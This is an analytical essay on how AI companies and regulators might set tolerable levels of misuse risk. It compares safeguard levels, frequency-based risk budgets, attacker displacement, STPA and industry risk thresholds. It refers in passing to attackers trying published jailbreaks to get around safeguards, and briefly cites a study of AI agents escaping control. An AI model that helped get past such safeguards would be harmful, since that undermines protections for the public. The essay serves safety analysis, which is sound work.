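*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

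The graders work at SaferAI and took their criteria from Campos and colleagues, who want developers to state a tolerable risk. A company that deliberately relies on expert judgement therefore loses marks for its choice of method. But that doesn't explain all the low scores. Stelling and colleagues object to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" when they aren't defined by measurable conditions, whether in numbers or in words. The grades are also limited because they predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy and record only whether a company made a commitment, not how well it would work.

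Outsiders can challenge a verbal risk rating without replacing it with a number. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers AI systems automating research. It criticised the rigour of the argument and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low. The review was not about misuse, but reviewers could examine a misuse case in the same way.

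Outside reviewers would need permission from the company or its overseers. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The commentator Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August report, and he thinks it should next time.

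Governments have no established way to settle such disputes either. When Anthropic released its Fable model to the public, some officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says the officials passed on their concerns informally because there was no lasting system for evaluating a model before release.

Critics also worry about how easily a company can change its own rules. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's basic design principle and argues that the 2026 rewrite broke promises people had relied on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is less critical, arguing that, on balance, a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow.

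### Could there be levels for safeguards?

Feakins and colleagues compare Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels with the safety integrity levels (SILs) used in process industries, but the schemes are less alike than their names suggest. Engineers choose an integrity level to achieve a calculated reduction in risk, and a SIL 2 system from any manufacturer fails between 0.1% and 1% of the time. Google DeepMind's levels describe how dangerous a model is, while Anthropic's describe a set of protections. That makes Anthropic's more like integrity levels, but they don't specify a failure rate.

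Integrity levels also come from industry standards, whereas each AI company writes its own levels. Feakins and colleagues would like standards for each hazard the AI levels cover, like those carmakers have. They acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels. Anthropic, by contrast, has stopped defining AI Safety Levels for future models.

GovAI proposes something closer to a common standard. It wants companies to test their safeguards on shared sets of requests, with separate results for each type of biological risk. Companies would also report how easily users can get past the safeguards, how capable the model is when they do, and how often the safeguards block harmless questions. Each major version of a product would need its own assessment, since a model may have weaker safeguards on one platform than on another. Vetted scientists could get fewer restrictions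 in return for closer oversight.

GovAI then sketches how assessors might combine results on the model's safeguards, access controls and monitoring into a single "safeguard level". A level high enough to protect against novices might be too low against a well-funded group.

A company's safeguard level can depend heavily on how assessors combine its scores. In an invented example, they rate jailbreak resistance, identity checks and monitoring from 1 to 4. One company gets 4, 4 and 1, and another gets 3 for everything. Averaging the scores puts both companies at level 3, but using the lowest score puts the first at level 1. Averaging makes sense if an attacker has to defeat all three safeguards, because a strong one can then make up for a weak one. The lowest score is the better guide if poor monitoring would let somebody sell jailbroken access for months without the company noticing.

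Shared tests would not make results fully comparable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) warns that two results may allow a fair comparison of performance on a task without supporting equal conclusions about safeguards or biological risk. A model's score can even depend on how long it is set to reason, which evaluators don't always report.

### What is lost without a number

Suppose experts judge two sets of safeguards to be adequate. One has excellent classifiers and loose identity checks, and the other has the reverse. A company that knows only that both are adequate has no reason to pay more for either. If it knew that the first let through one campaign in 200 and the second let through one in 1,000, it could decide whether the fivefold reduction was worth the cost. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards for biology because researchers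 are still working out how to measure the safeguards' resilience.

A company also can't work out from its model's tier how much protection it needs. The fictional company had to reduce its risk by a factor of 200. If its next model doubled the added chance of success, from 0.01 to 0.02, it would need to reduce the risk by a factor of 400. But both models might fall between the lower and higher thresholds and need the same safeguards. GovAI tries to fix this by asking companies to specify how their requirements will become stricter as uplift grows within a tier. Without a tolerable risk, though, companies would still have to judge how much stricter to make them.

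Defenders of expert judgement reply that an invented number doesn't supply the missing information. The factor of 200 was based on an assumed 2 serious attempts a year. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 20, the company needs to reduce the risk by a factor of between 20 and 2,000, and 200 is just the value it picked from that range. They think the company would do better to have experts argue about the evidence than defend a figure none of them believes.

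xAI's framework of August 2025 shows that a precise threshold can still say little about risk. The company aimed to keep its model from answering more than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute points out that xAI did not connect this figure to any particular threat or safeguard. It is also a rate per request, so somebody who made 50 independent tries would have a 92% chance of getting an answer.

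The reply is a stronger objection to deriving a required reduction than to ranking safeguards. If two sets of safeguards face the same attackers, the number of attempts cancels out, and only the failure probabilities matter. Those are uncertain too, and the ranking can change with the attackers. Identity checks might stop more novices, while better classifiers might do more against a group that can buy false identities. But a company could test whether the ranking changes without knowing how many attacks to expect.

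Even a very uncertain estimate can show that safeguards are inadequate. If the required reduction in risk is between 20-fold and 2,000-fold, safeguards that stop only four attackers in five, a fivefold reduction, are not enough anywhere in the range. Experts could use a calculation like this as one piece of evidence and still make the final decision. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have started to build risk models of this kind, using estimates of attackers' resources and patience, and to look for the factors that change the remaining risk most.

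## The case against frequency reasoning for deliberate attacks

People who favour capability tiers avoid stating a yearly frequency of attacks because nobody can estimate it well. Other critics object to the calculation itself, so better data would not satisfy them. Some point out that attackers react to defences. Others say that a list of barriers leaves out many of the ways accidents happen, that the chance of a mistake in the argument is higher than the tiny probability it produces, or that nobody should set an acceptable rate for mass murder. A developer can accept any one of these objections without accepting the rest.

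### Attackers choose the weakest route

American officials have often ranked terrorist threats with the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm it does. The risk budget for AI misuse multiplies similar quantities. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that methods based on this formula can lead governments to fund the wrong defences, partly because the terms depend on each other.

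For example, suppose the fictional company from the risk budget sells a chatbot and a research tool for biologists. Two people a year attempt an attack, and unrestricted help from either product would add 0.01 to each person's chance of success. The probability that safeguards fail during a campaign is 0.1 for the chatbot and 0.08 for the research tool, so both attackers choose the chatbot. The expected number of extra successful attacks is therefore 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 a year.

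The company now improves the chatbot's safeguards until they fail in 0.01 of campaigns. An analyst who assumes that people will keep attacking the chatbot calculates a new frequency of 0.0002. But the research tool is now the easier route, so the attackers switch to it, and the true frequency is 2 × 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0016. The company expected to cut the risk by 90% but cut it by only 20%. It could not have predicted this from past records, because nobody had attacked the research tool before.

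The improvement could even do harm. Suppose the research tool's safeguards actually fail in 15% of campaigns, and attackers had avoided the tool only because they thought it was well defended. If the improvement drove them from the chatbot to the research tool, the frequency would rise to 0.003.

Attackers can also investigate their options before choosing. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attack on one of two ports. It has a 30% chance of success at port A and 60% at port B, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. If the attacker knows only these odds, he should choose B, so the defender should protect B. But if he can find out in advance whether an attack on B would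 work, he will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it would not. Protecting only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 576,000.

If the attacker can investigate both ports, and picks A whenever both attacks would work, the average death toll is 342,000 with only B protected and 144,000 with both protected. Brown and Cox therefore recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence with the least bad worst case across everything the attacker might know. Someone planning to misuse an AI model can easily do this kind of research by opening accounts, trying published jailbreaks and checking FAR.AI's leaderboard.

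Historical data can mislead a defender too. Brown and Cox give an invented record of two kinds of attack:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row would strengthen the defences against attack A, which seems four times as likely to succeed as attack B. But A has the higher success rate only because elite attackers usually chose it. If the new defences push attackers towards B, each group will succeed about twice as often as before. An AI company that compared breaches of its two products could make the same mistake if skilled attackers had mostly used one of them.

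### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

These objections featured in a 2008 dispute over the American government's assessment of bioterrorism. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had used a computer model to rank the risks from 28 biological agents. Experts estimated the probability of each decision a terrorist might make, and the model treated those decisions as random events. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It advised DHS to correct this and other faults before basing decisions on the assessment. Gerald Brown, Cox's co-author, worked on the committee's review, so their paper and the review are not independent.

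The committee also told DHS to remove the stage that estimated how often terrorists would start an attack. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report, describes several replacements. In one, the defender invests in visible defences, the attacker observes them and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has prepared.

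This works well for deciding where to spend money. Suppose the fictional company can either leave its two products with failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.08 or bring both to 0.03. Attackers will use the weaker product, so the second option is better because it lowers that product's failure probability from 0.08 to 0.03, however many attackers there are. Whether 0.03 is good enough to release the products still depends on the number of attempts. At 2 attempts a year, the frequency would be 2 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0006, six times the company's limit. At 0.2 a year, it would be within the limit.

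DHS (2008) replied that its experts had already considered how terrorists think when estimating the probabilities. It also objected that some of the committee's models assume an attacker who always knows which choice will do the most damage. DHS thought this unrealistic for biological weapons, whose effects even the government could not always predict with its models. It argued that planning for such an attacker amounts to planning for the worst case.

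Brown and Cox answered the first point in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011): experts can't take account of something that terrorists know and they don't. That is a good answer, but the point about all-knowing attackers still has some force, because a novice may not know which chatbot has the weakest safeguards or which answer would help most. The assumption that attackers know these things fits better once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, because then even a novice knows which chatbot to use.

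Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's choices with probabilities, and the committee called probability theory suited to the task. They object only to fixed probabilities for what the attacker will do. The budget described earlier, which counts every attacker against every product, partly avoids this mistake. In the two-product example, after the company improves the chatbot, it gives 0.0002 + 0.0016 = 0.0018 attacks a year, which correctly shows that the research tool is now the main problem.

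Such a budget still assumes a fixed total number of attempts. News of weak safeguards could attract more attackers, while strong safeguards on both products might persuade some to give up. If the company reduced both failure probabilities to 0.01 and attempts fell from 2 to 0.5 a year, the risk would fall 40-fold, to 0.00005. If attempts stayed at 2 a year, it would fall only tenfold. Because attempts can depend on safeguards, assuming a fixed rate can overstate the risk as well as understate it.

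### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Another objection applies even without an attacker. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that traditional methods treat accidents as chains of failures, so engineers look for parts that might break and put barriers between one failure and the next. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she says that accidents increasingly happen while the parts are working as designed. She wants engineers to treat safety as a control problem, which means keeping the whole system, including its managers and software, out of dangerous states.

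Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic system designed to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas, closed the outlet. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves. By Leveson's account, none of the protections failed, so an analyst who multiplied the failure probabilities of the flare system and the relief valves would have missed the accident.

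Something similar could happen with safeguards against misuse. Suppose a company bans an account after its output classifier blocks three answers. The company then improves its refusal training, and the model declines most dangerous requests, so the classifier has fewer answers to block. Fewer accounts reach the three-block limit, and a persistent attacker can keep trying for months. Both the refusals and the classifier work as designed. But a risk budget would show only an improvement, because the risk figure for refusal training falls and nobody thinks to raise the one for account controls.

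Leveson's method for finding such problems is STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe, and work out what might cause that. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, gives four possibilities to check for every action. For an account ban, they might be:

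- The company fails to ban somebody who is extracting dangerous answers.
- It bans a harmless scientist, and staff respond by exempting her whole laboratory from the classifiers.
- It bans an attacker after he has got what he needs.
- It lifts a ban too soon.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an imaginary but typical AI developer. It covers AI agents that escape control inside a company, not outside attackers, but some of its findings matter for misuse. The public documents it used named a person or body with authority to expand a model's use, but none with authority to restrict it. A safety case that promises to correct a deployment within a month, as Clymer and colleagues' does, needs somebody who can order the correction.

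Some evidence suggests that STPA finds problems other methods miss. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant that had already had a costly incident. One team used a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which experts work through a design looking for deviations from normal conditions. The team added checks in the style of layer of protection analysis and recommended 436 actions. It still missed the need for a particular valve to close during a shutdown, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing about the incident, used STPA and identified the problem. It had less than half the people and time. But this is only one plant, and Leveson, who developed the approach behind STPA, admits that very few scientific comparisons have been done.

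A supporter of risk budgets can accept all this and use STPA to find scenarios before calculating their frequencies. The fertiliser comparison shows that the first team's list was incomplete, but the arithmetic can still be useful for the items on it. Carlucci and colleagues reject numerical modelling for loss of control because there are no past catastrophes to learn from and no agreed way to break the problem into steps. But they note that researchers have applied it to AI-assisted hacking, which has a standard description of attack steps and decades of data.

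STPA also leaves the company to decide what to fix first. It lists ways to lose control but doesn't estimate how likely each one is, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would produce different lists. Mylius suggests starting with the highest-priority losses. But ranking by severity doesn't help a company choose between two problems that could both lead to a mass-casualty attack. If it can fix only one this month, it has to guess which is more likely to lead to an attack, or choose the easier fix.

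### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

At Moerdijk, everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, so they thought a runaway reaction was impossible. Tests had once supported this belief, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. Even a very low probability calculated by the plant's engineers would have been unreliable once that assumption was false.

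Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point into a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A developer's calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of the harmful event (X) if the argument about its probability is sound (A). To get the overall probability, somebody must also estimate the chance that the argument is flawed and how likely the event would be in that case.

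When the fictional company counted its four safeguards separately, it got one extra successful attack in a million years. Over a single year, a frequency this low is practically the same as a probability, so P(X|A) is 0.000001. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and the safeguards stop nobody, which would bring the frequency back to 0.02. The overall probability is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002.

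This is 200 times the company's figure and twice its tolerable limit. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so adding another safeguard to the calculation and claiming one attack in a billion years would barely reduce the probability. If a flawed argument meant that the safeguards were much weaker than expected but still stopped nine attackers in ten, the overall probability would be about 0.00002, which is within the limit but still about 20 times the company's figure.

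Credit caps partly deal with this. Suppose tests suggest that a safeguard has a 0.001 probability of failing, but there is a 10% chance that the tests are misleading and the safeguard does nothing. Its overall failure probability is 0.001 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1, or about 0.1. Better test results would hardly change that figure, because almost all of it comes from the chance that the tests are misleading. A tenfold cap therefore makes sense for an analyst who puts that chance at about 10%, and a cap of about a hundredfold for one who puts it at 1%.

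A cap also makes a company less likely to greatly understate its risk. With the grouped safeguards and the cap, the fictional company claimed 0.0001 attacks a year. If there is again a 1% chance that the safeguards stop nobody, the overall figure is 0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0003. This is three times the claim, rather than 200 times, but it is still three times the limit. A cap on each layer can't fully protect against an error that affects every layer at once, which is why ONR also limits the combined credit for several minor systems. Capping safeguard credit also doesn't help if the company has badly underestimated the number of attackers.

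One reply is that the 1% is itself a guess. The formula gives no way to estimate the chance of a flaw, or what would happen if there were one, and some flaws make a risk look too high. Expert judgement has the same problem, since experts who call a risk "very low" may also be wrong. As an objection, the formula is strongest against very small figures. If the company had claimed a probability of 0.01 a year, the same 1% doubt would have raised it only to about 0.0101. The formula is therefore a reason to distrust tiny figures, as Bridges and colleagues do for other reasons, but it doesn't rule out calculating frequencies.

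### Prohibition

Some people would object to the fictional company's budget even if every number in it were right. At 1,000 deaths per attack, its limit of 0.0001 attacks a year allows an average of 0.1 deaths a year. Refineries and airlines work with similar figures for accidental deaths, but deaths in an attack would be murders. On this view, a company should not plan for an acceptable number of massacres any more than a government should set a quota for torture.

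The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no quota either. It bans countries from making or keeping biological agents except in types and quantities they can justify for peaceful purposes such as medicine. Engineers also use prohibitions, such as the FAA's rule on single failures. Prohibitions are useful in practice because a favourable calculation can't override them. This matters when the people doing the calculations want a particular answer, as some LOPA analysts do.

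An AI company can prohibit only its own actions. Attacks are already illegal, and another prohibition wouldn't eliminate them. But the company could, for example, refuse to release any model that would significantly help someone make a biological weapon, whatever safeguards the model had. Outsiders could check compliance by testing the model, and nobody would have to count attackers.

Someone would still have to define "significantly", because textbooks and search engines also help attackers a little, and a ban on any help at all would cover them too. Whoever sets a threshold above zero is deciding how much extra risk is too small to forbid. They may do this without a number, but they need some idea of how much the help would raise the chance of an attack. A ban could also keep useful models from doctors and scientists while attackers turned to a rival's model. Prohibition is easier to defend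 for actions with little legitimate use, such as selling an unrestricted biology model to anonymous customers, than for releasing capable models in general.

### Naming the attacker

Nuclear regulators write a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers a plant must be able to withstand, without estimating how often anyone will attack. In the United States, these attackers include a well-trained group willing to kill and die, armed with automatic weapons and explosives and possibly helped by an employee. The exact details are secret. Guards must defend the plant against mock attackers in regular exercises.

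An AI regulator could similarly require safeguards to withstand a specified attacker, for example a novice who has $30,000 and six months and knows every published jailbreak. The safeguards would pass if a red team with the same resources could not get dangerous answers. Developers already describe attackers this way in their capability thresholds. Specifying an attacker also addresses displacement, provided the red team may try every product and choose the weakest.

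But choosing which attacker to plan for involves a judgement about likelihood. A regulator that plans for a dozen armed men instead of a hundred must think that a hundred are much less likely to come, or that stopping them is the army's job. In the earlier effort example, the safeguards would have passed a test against somebody who gave up after three months, but the test result alone would not have shown that more patient attackers still put the company far over its limit.

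Choosing the strongest imaginable attacker doesn't solve the problem, because a company could then spend without limit and still fail the test. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* criticises American officials for focusing on worst cases and neglecting probability while domestic security spending rose by more than a trillion dollars in the decade after the September 2001 attacks. The extra measures would have had to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year to justify their cost, even on assumptions that favoured them. This figure concerns conventional security spending rather than pandemics, which could kill far more people, but it shows why someone who refuses to estimate likelihood at all has trouble saying when to stop spending.

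### Strategies without probabilities

A company could instead adopt protections that help against many dangers. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) draws on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. Some make a system sturdier, for example by adding a margin of strength or switching it to a safe state when something unusual happens. Others help detect trouble early, find hazards before release, or introduce a product in stages. Strategies against opponents include deception and random changes to the defences. An AI company might not tell users when a classifier has flagged them, so attackers learn less from each failure.

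These strategies are useful when nobody can list everything that might go wrong, but less helpful for deciding how much protection is enough. Engineers can build a lift several times stronger than it needs to be because they know roughly how much it will carry. To give its safeguards a similar margin, a company has to know how strong the attacks will be. Gutfraind and Bier suggest choosing strategies by how much a failure would matter, what resources are available and whether the system has adversaries. This avoids stating a probability, but deciding whether the system has adversaries still requires a judgment about whether anyone is likely to attack.

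Gutfraind and Bier accept that using probabilities may make protection more cost-effective once enough data exist. They also warn that overlapping safety systems can add cost and complexity and create new ways to fail, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A developer considering a second classifier therefore has to ask how many more attackers it would stop, how many harmless questions it would block, and whether it would interfere with the first.

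## What level of risk is tolerable, and who decides

The fictional company in the earlier examples may cause at most 0.0001 successful attacks a year, but its calculation doesn't show where that limit came from. Regulators in other industries have had to set similar limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed how they did so in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and found three main methods. Some regulators look at the risks people already accept, for instance by driving. A few weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied the number from another industry or country.

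### Limits on the risk to one person

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) starts with the risk to an individual. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for almost all workers, and the limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for both groups.

Between these limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It can refuse a further safety measure only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the grouped version of the fictional misuse budget, better screening of DNA orders would cut the frequency of attacks from 0.0001 to 0.00002 a year. At 1,000 deaths per attack, this would save an average of 0.08 lives a year, worth $800,000 if each life is valued at $10 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a measure costing $1 million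 a year, but under ALARP the company would probably have to pay for it. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, adds that judgements about gross disproportion should take account of whether many people could die at once.

Requiring a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) can't replace a limit on how high the risk may be. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* that a risk can be ALARP and still be high. A company with a very dangerous model and no affordable safeguards could satisfy ALARP by doing nothing.

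The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its safety goals on a comparison between nuclear power and the other dangers people face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average risk of dying in an accident for people living near a plant. When the commission adopted the goals in the 1980s, accidents killed about 1 in 2,000 Americans a year, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. Another goal applies the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer. According to Koessler and colleagues, the commission uses these goals to help decide which new safety requirements to impose on nuclear plants generally.

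Limits on individual risk don't work well for harm that could happen to anyone in the world. If somebody used an AI model to kill 1,000 people every year, the average annual risk across 8 billion people would be about 1 in 8 million. This is well below HSE's threshold of 1 in a million, so a regulator who looked only at individual risk would classify it as broadly acceptable.

### Many small accidents or one enormous one

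HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years (0.0002 a year). For accidents of other sizes, analysts draw a curve showing the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people, for each value of *N*. The slope of the curve shows how much worse they consider large accidents to be than small ones.

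British analysts often extend HSE's figure to accidents of other sizes by allowing a tenth of the frequency for ten times as many deaths, which keeps the expected deaths per year the same for each size. Under the Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues report, the allowed frequency falls faster, with the square of the number of deaths. The limit allows accidents that kill 10 people at a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, and accidents that kill 100 at 10⁻⁷.

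| Deaths | HSE's figure, extended | Dutch nuclear limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ a year | 10⁻⁵ a year |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ a year | 10⁻⁹ a year |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ a year | 10⁻¹⁵ a year |

Suppose one kind of accident happens every year and kills 10 people, and another happens once in 100,000 years and kills a million. Each causes an average of 10 deaths a year. By the British line, both are 1,000 times too frequent, but by the Dutch rule, the small accident is 100,000 times too frequent and the large one 10 billion times.

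Societies have good reasons to be especially averse to large accidents. Engineers can find and fix the cause of an accident that happens every year, but a society might not recover from losing a million people at once. The calculation also leaves out people who would die later because hospitals and food supplies had collapsed. However, a rule that gives large accidents much more weight can lead to more deaths. If a government spends money on preventing 5 expected deaths a year from a pandemic when the same money could prevent 10 from road accidents, 5 more people die each year on average.

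The Dutch rule also becomes impossible to apply to the worst attacks. Its limit for an attack that kills a million people is 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or once in about 70,000 times the age of the universe. Bridges and colleagues don't trust any calculated frequency below 10⁻⁴, so no safety case could show that a developer had met this limit. A regulator this averse to a million deaths needs to prohibit certain releases or require particular safeguards.

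Official limits differ enormously even for accidents of the same size. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities considered a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year unacceptable and 10⁻⁶ acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss figures were 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ respectively. Some of this difference may be due to scope, since one tunnel should have a smaller allowance than a whole transport system. But a company that wanted to copy another industry's limit could still choose almost any number. The fictional company's limit of 10⁻⁴ equals the frequency the British authorities considered unacceptable, and is 100,000 times the one the Swiss did.

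### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues want AI developers to start setting limits on risk, mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Capability thresholds alone may trigger safeguards for a harmless ability, or unintentionally allow a much greater risk from hacking than from biology. A company can treat the two risks consistently by measuring both in expected deaths. Like Levy and Perl, Koessler and colleagues favour setting the limit in advance, and a regulator can then leave the company to find the cheapest safeguards that meet it.

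The main argument against this is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might want to attack. Even with better information, a company that can't change its limit may be tempted to lower its risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different steps of an attack, so that it's harder for any one expert to steer the result. They also want regulators to check the estimates. For now, they think a limit on risk should inform the decision whether to release a model, but not determine it.

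They suggest that limits for AI might cover 12 months, to match companies' yearly planning, but warn that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. A company that counted only this year's attacks would miss an attack three years from now by someone it helped this year. It would do better to count the future attacks it expects from each year's use of the model.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common scale for comparing developers. For each route of attack, they calculate

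*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. They subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it, then add up the differences for all the routes.

They also multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. Public API access has a factor of 1. A model that anyone can download has a factor of 2, because users can remove its safeguards. If only vetted customers have access, the factor ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for hostile governments, which could pose as legitimate customers.

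One estimate of the harm from AI-assisted hacking is for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. It assumes, for example, that criminals make 50,000 ransomware attempts on large companies a year and that the model would add 5,000. If 60% of the extra attempts succeeded and each success cost $4 million, the added harm would be $12 billion a year. Ten such calculations total $67.9 billion a year for public access, $39.3 billion with safety filters and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers can use the model. To bring the total below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

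Anterola and colleagues describe most of their inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. They are more confident that public access would add more than $1 billion in costs, because their estimate stays above that amount even if cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year instead of the $500 billion they assume. But nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and other common crimes. They estimate that a model unable to complete even one full attack on a simulated corporate network would still add about $49.9 billion. Their calculation therefore gives little reason to treat the most capable hacking models differently from weaker ones. It also leaves out how AI helps defenders.

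The choice of $1 billion also needs defending. The figure comes from a Californian law, where it describes the damage from a single catastrophic incident. As a limit on expected harm per year, it would allow an average of one $1 billion incident every year. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. Their proposed threshold, which doesn't depend on it, would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the simulated 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget.

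They decline to give a figure for biology because nobody has observed enough sophisticated attacks to estimate any of the three quantities in the formula. They also know of no biological test that is hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover every stage of an attack. They suggest a future threshold might apply when simulations based on expert estimates show that a model could double an attacker's chance of success, mainly by helping with difficult physical stages such as acquiring or delivering a pathogen.

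However, doubling an attempt's chance of success can add very different amounts of risk. With 2 attempts a year, doubling a chance of 0.0006 adds 0.0012 attacks a year, 12 times the fictional company's limit. Doubling a chance of 0.00001 adds only 0.00002, well within the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend measuring added risk in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

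### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Anterola and colleagues give the same figures for New York's RAISE Act. Neither definition specifies how likely such an incident must be before the risk is too high. HSE's criterion also starts at about 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency.

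SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but Anterola and colleagues note that it penalises them only for failing to follow their own framework. A company could therefore comply more easily by promising less.

Under the European Union's AI Act, measures against the most serious risks from general-purpose models should take account of how severe and probable those risks are. Companies can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must define and justify its criteria for deciding whether each serious risk is acceptable. The criteria are normally measurable tiers of capability, but can also include estimates of risk. The company may go ahead only if it judges both the individual risks and the overall risk to be acceptable.

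The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for dangerous abilities the tests missed, later improvements to the model, and the possibility that attackers will get around the safeguards. But it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. The fictional company could choose a factor of two or 100, and would have to persuade the regulator that its choice was appropriate.

None of these texts sets a tolerable frequency, and neither do the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The companies promised to define the level at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could express that level as an estimate of risk or in terms of model capabilities, and most have used capabilities.

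### Total or added risk

The fictional company counts only the attacks that its model adds. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this to counting the total, since a developer can't be responsible for every biological attack. But the added risk depends on what the developer compares its model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and its competitors' models among the comparisons that developers use.

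Comparing each model with the previous one can hide a steady rise in risk. If each new model adds 0.00008 attacks a year, every release is within the fictional company's limit of 0.0001, yet five releases together add 0.0004. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. They mention a similar rule in European transport, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. That rule works well when a new train replaces an old one, but a new AI model may add a danger without removing any, and may make the next comparison more lenient.

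Comparing a model with its competitors can be even more misleading. Suppose two companies sell equally dangerous models, which together cause 0.02 extra attacks a year. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model wouldn't help, because attackers would use the other one. Both would then report an added risk of zero. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies could justify acting recklessly by saying they expect their competitors to do the same.

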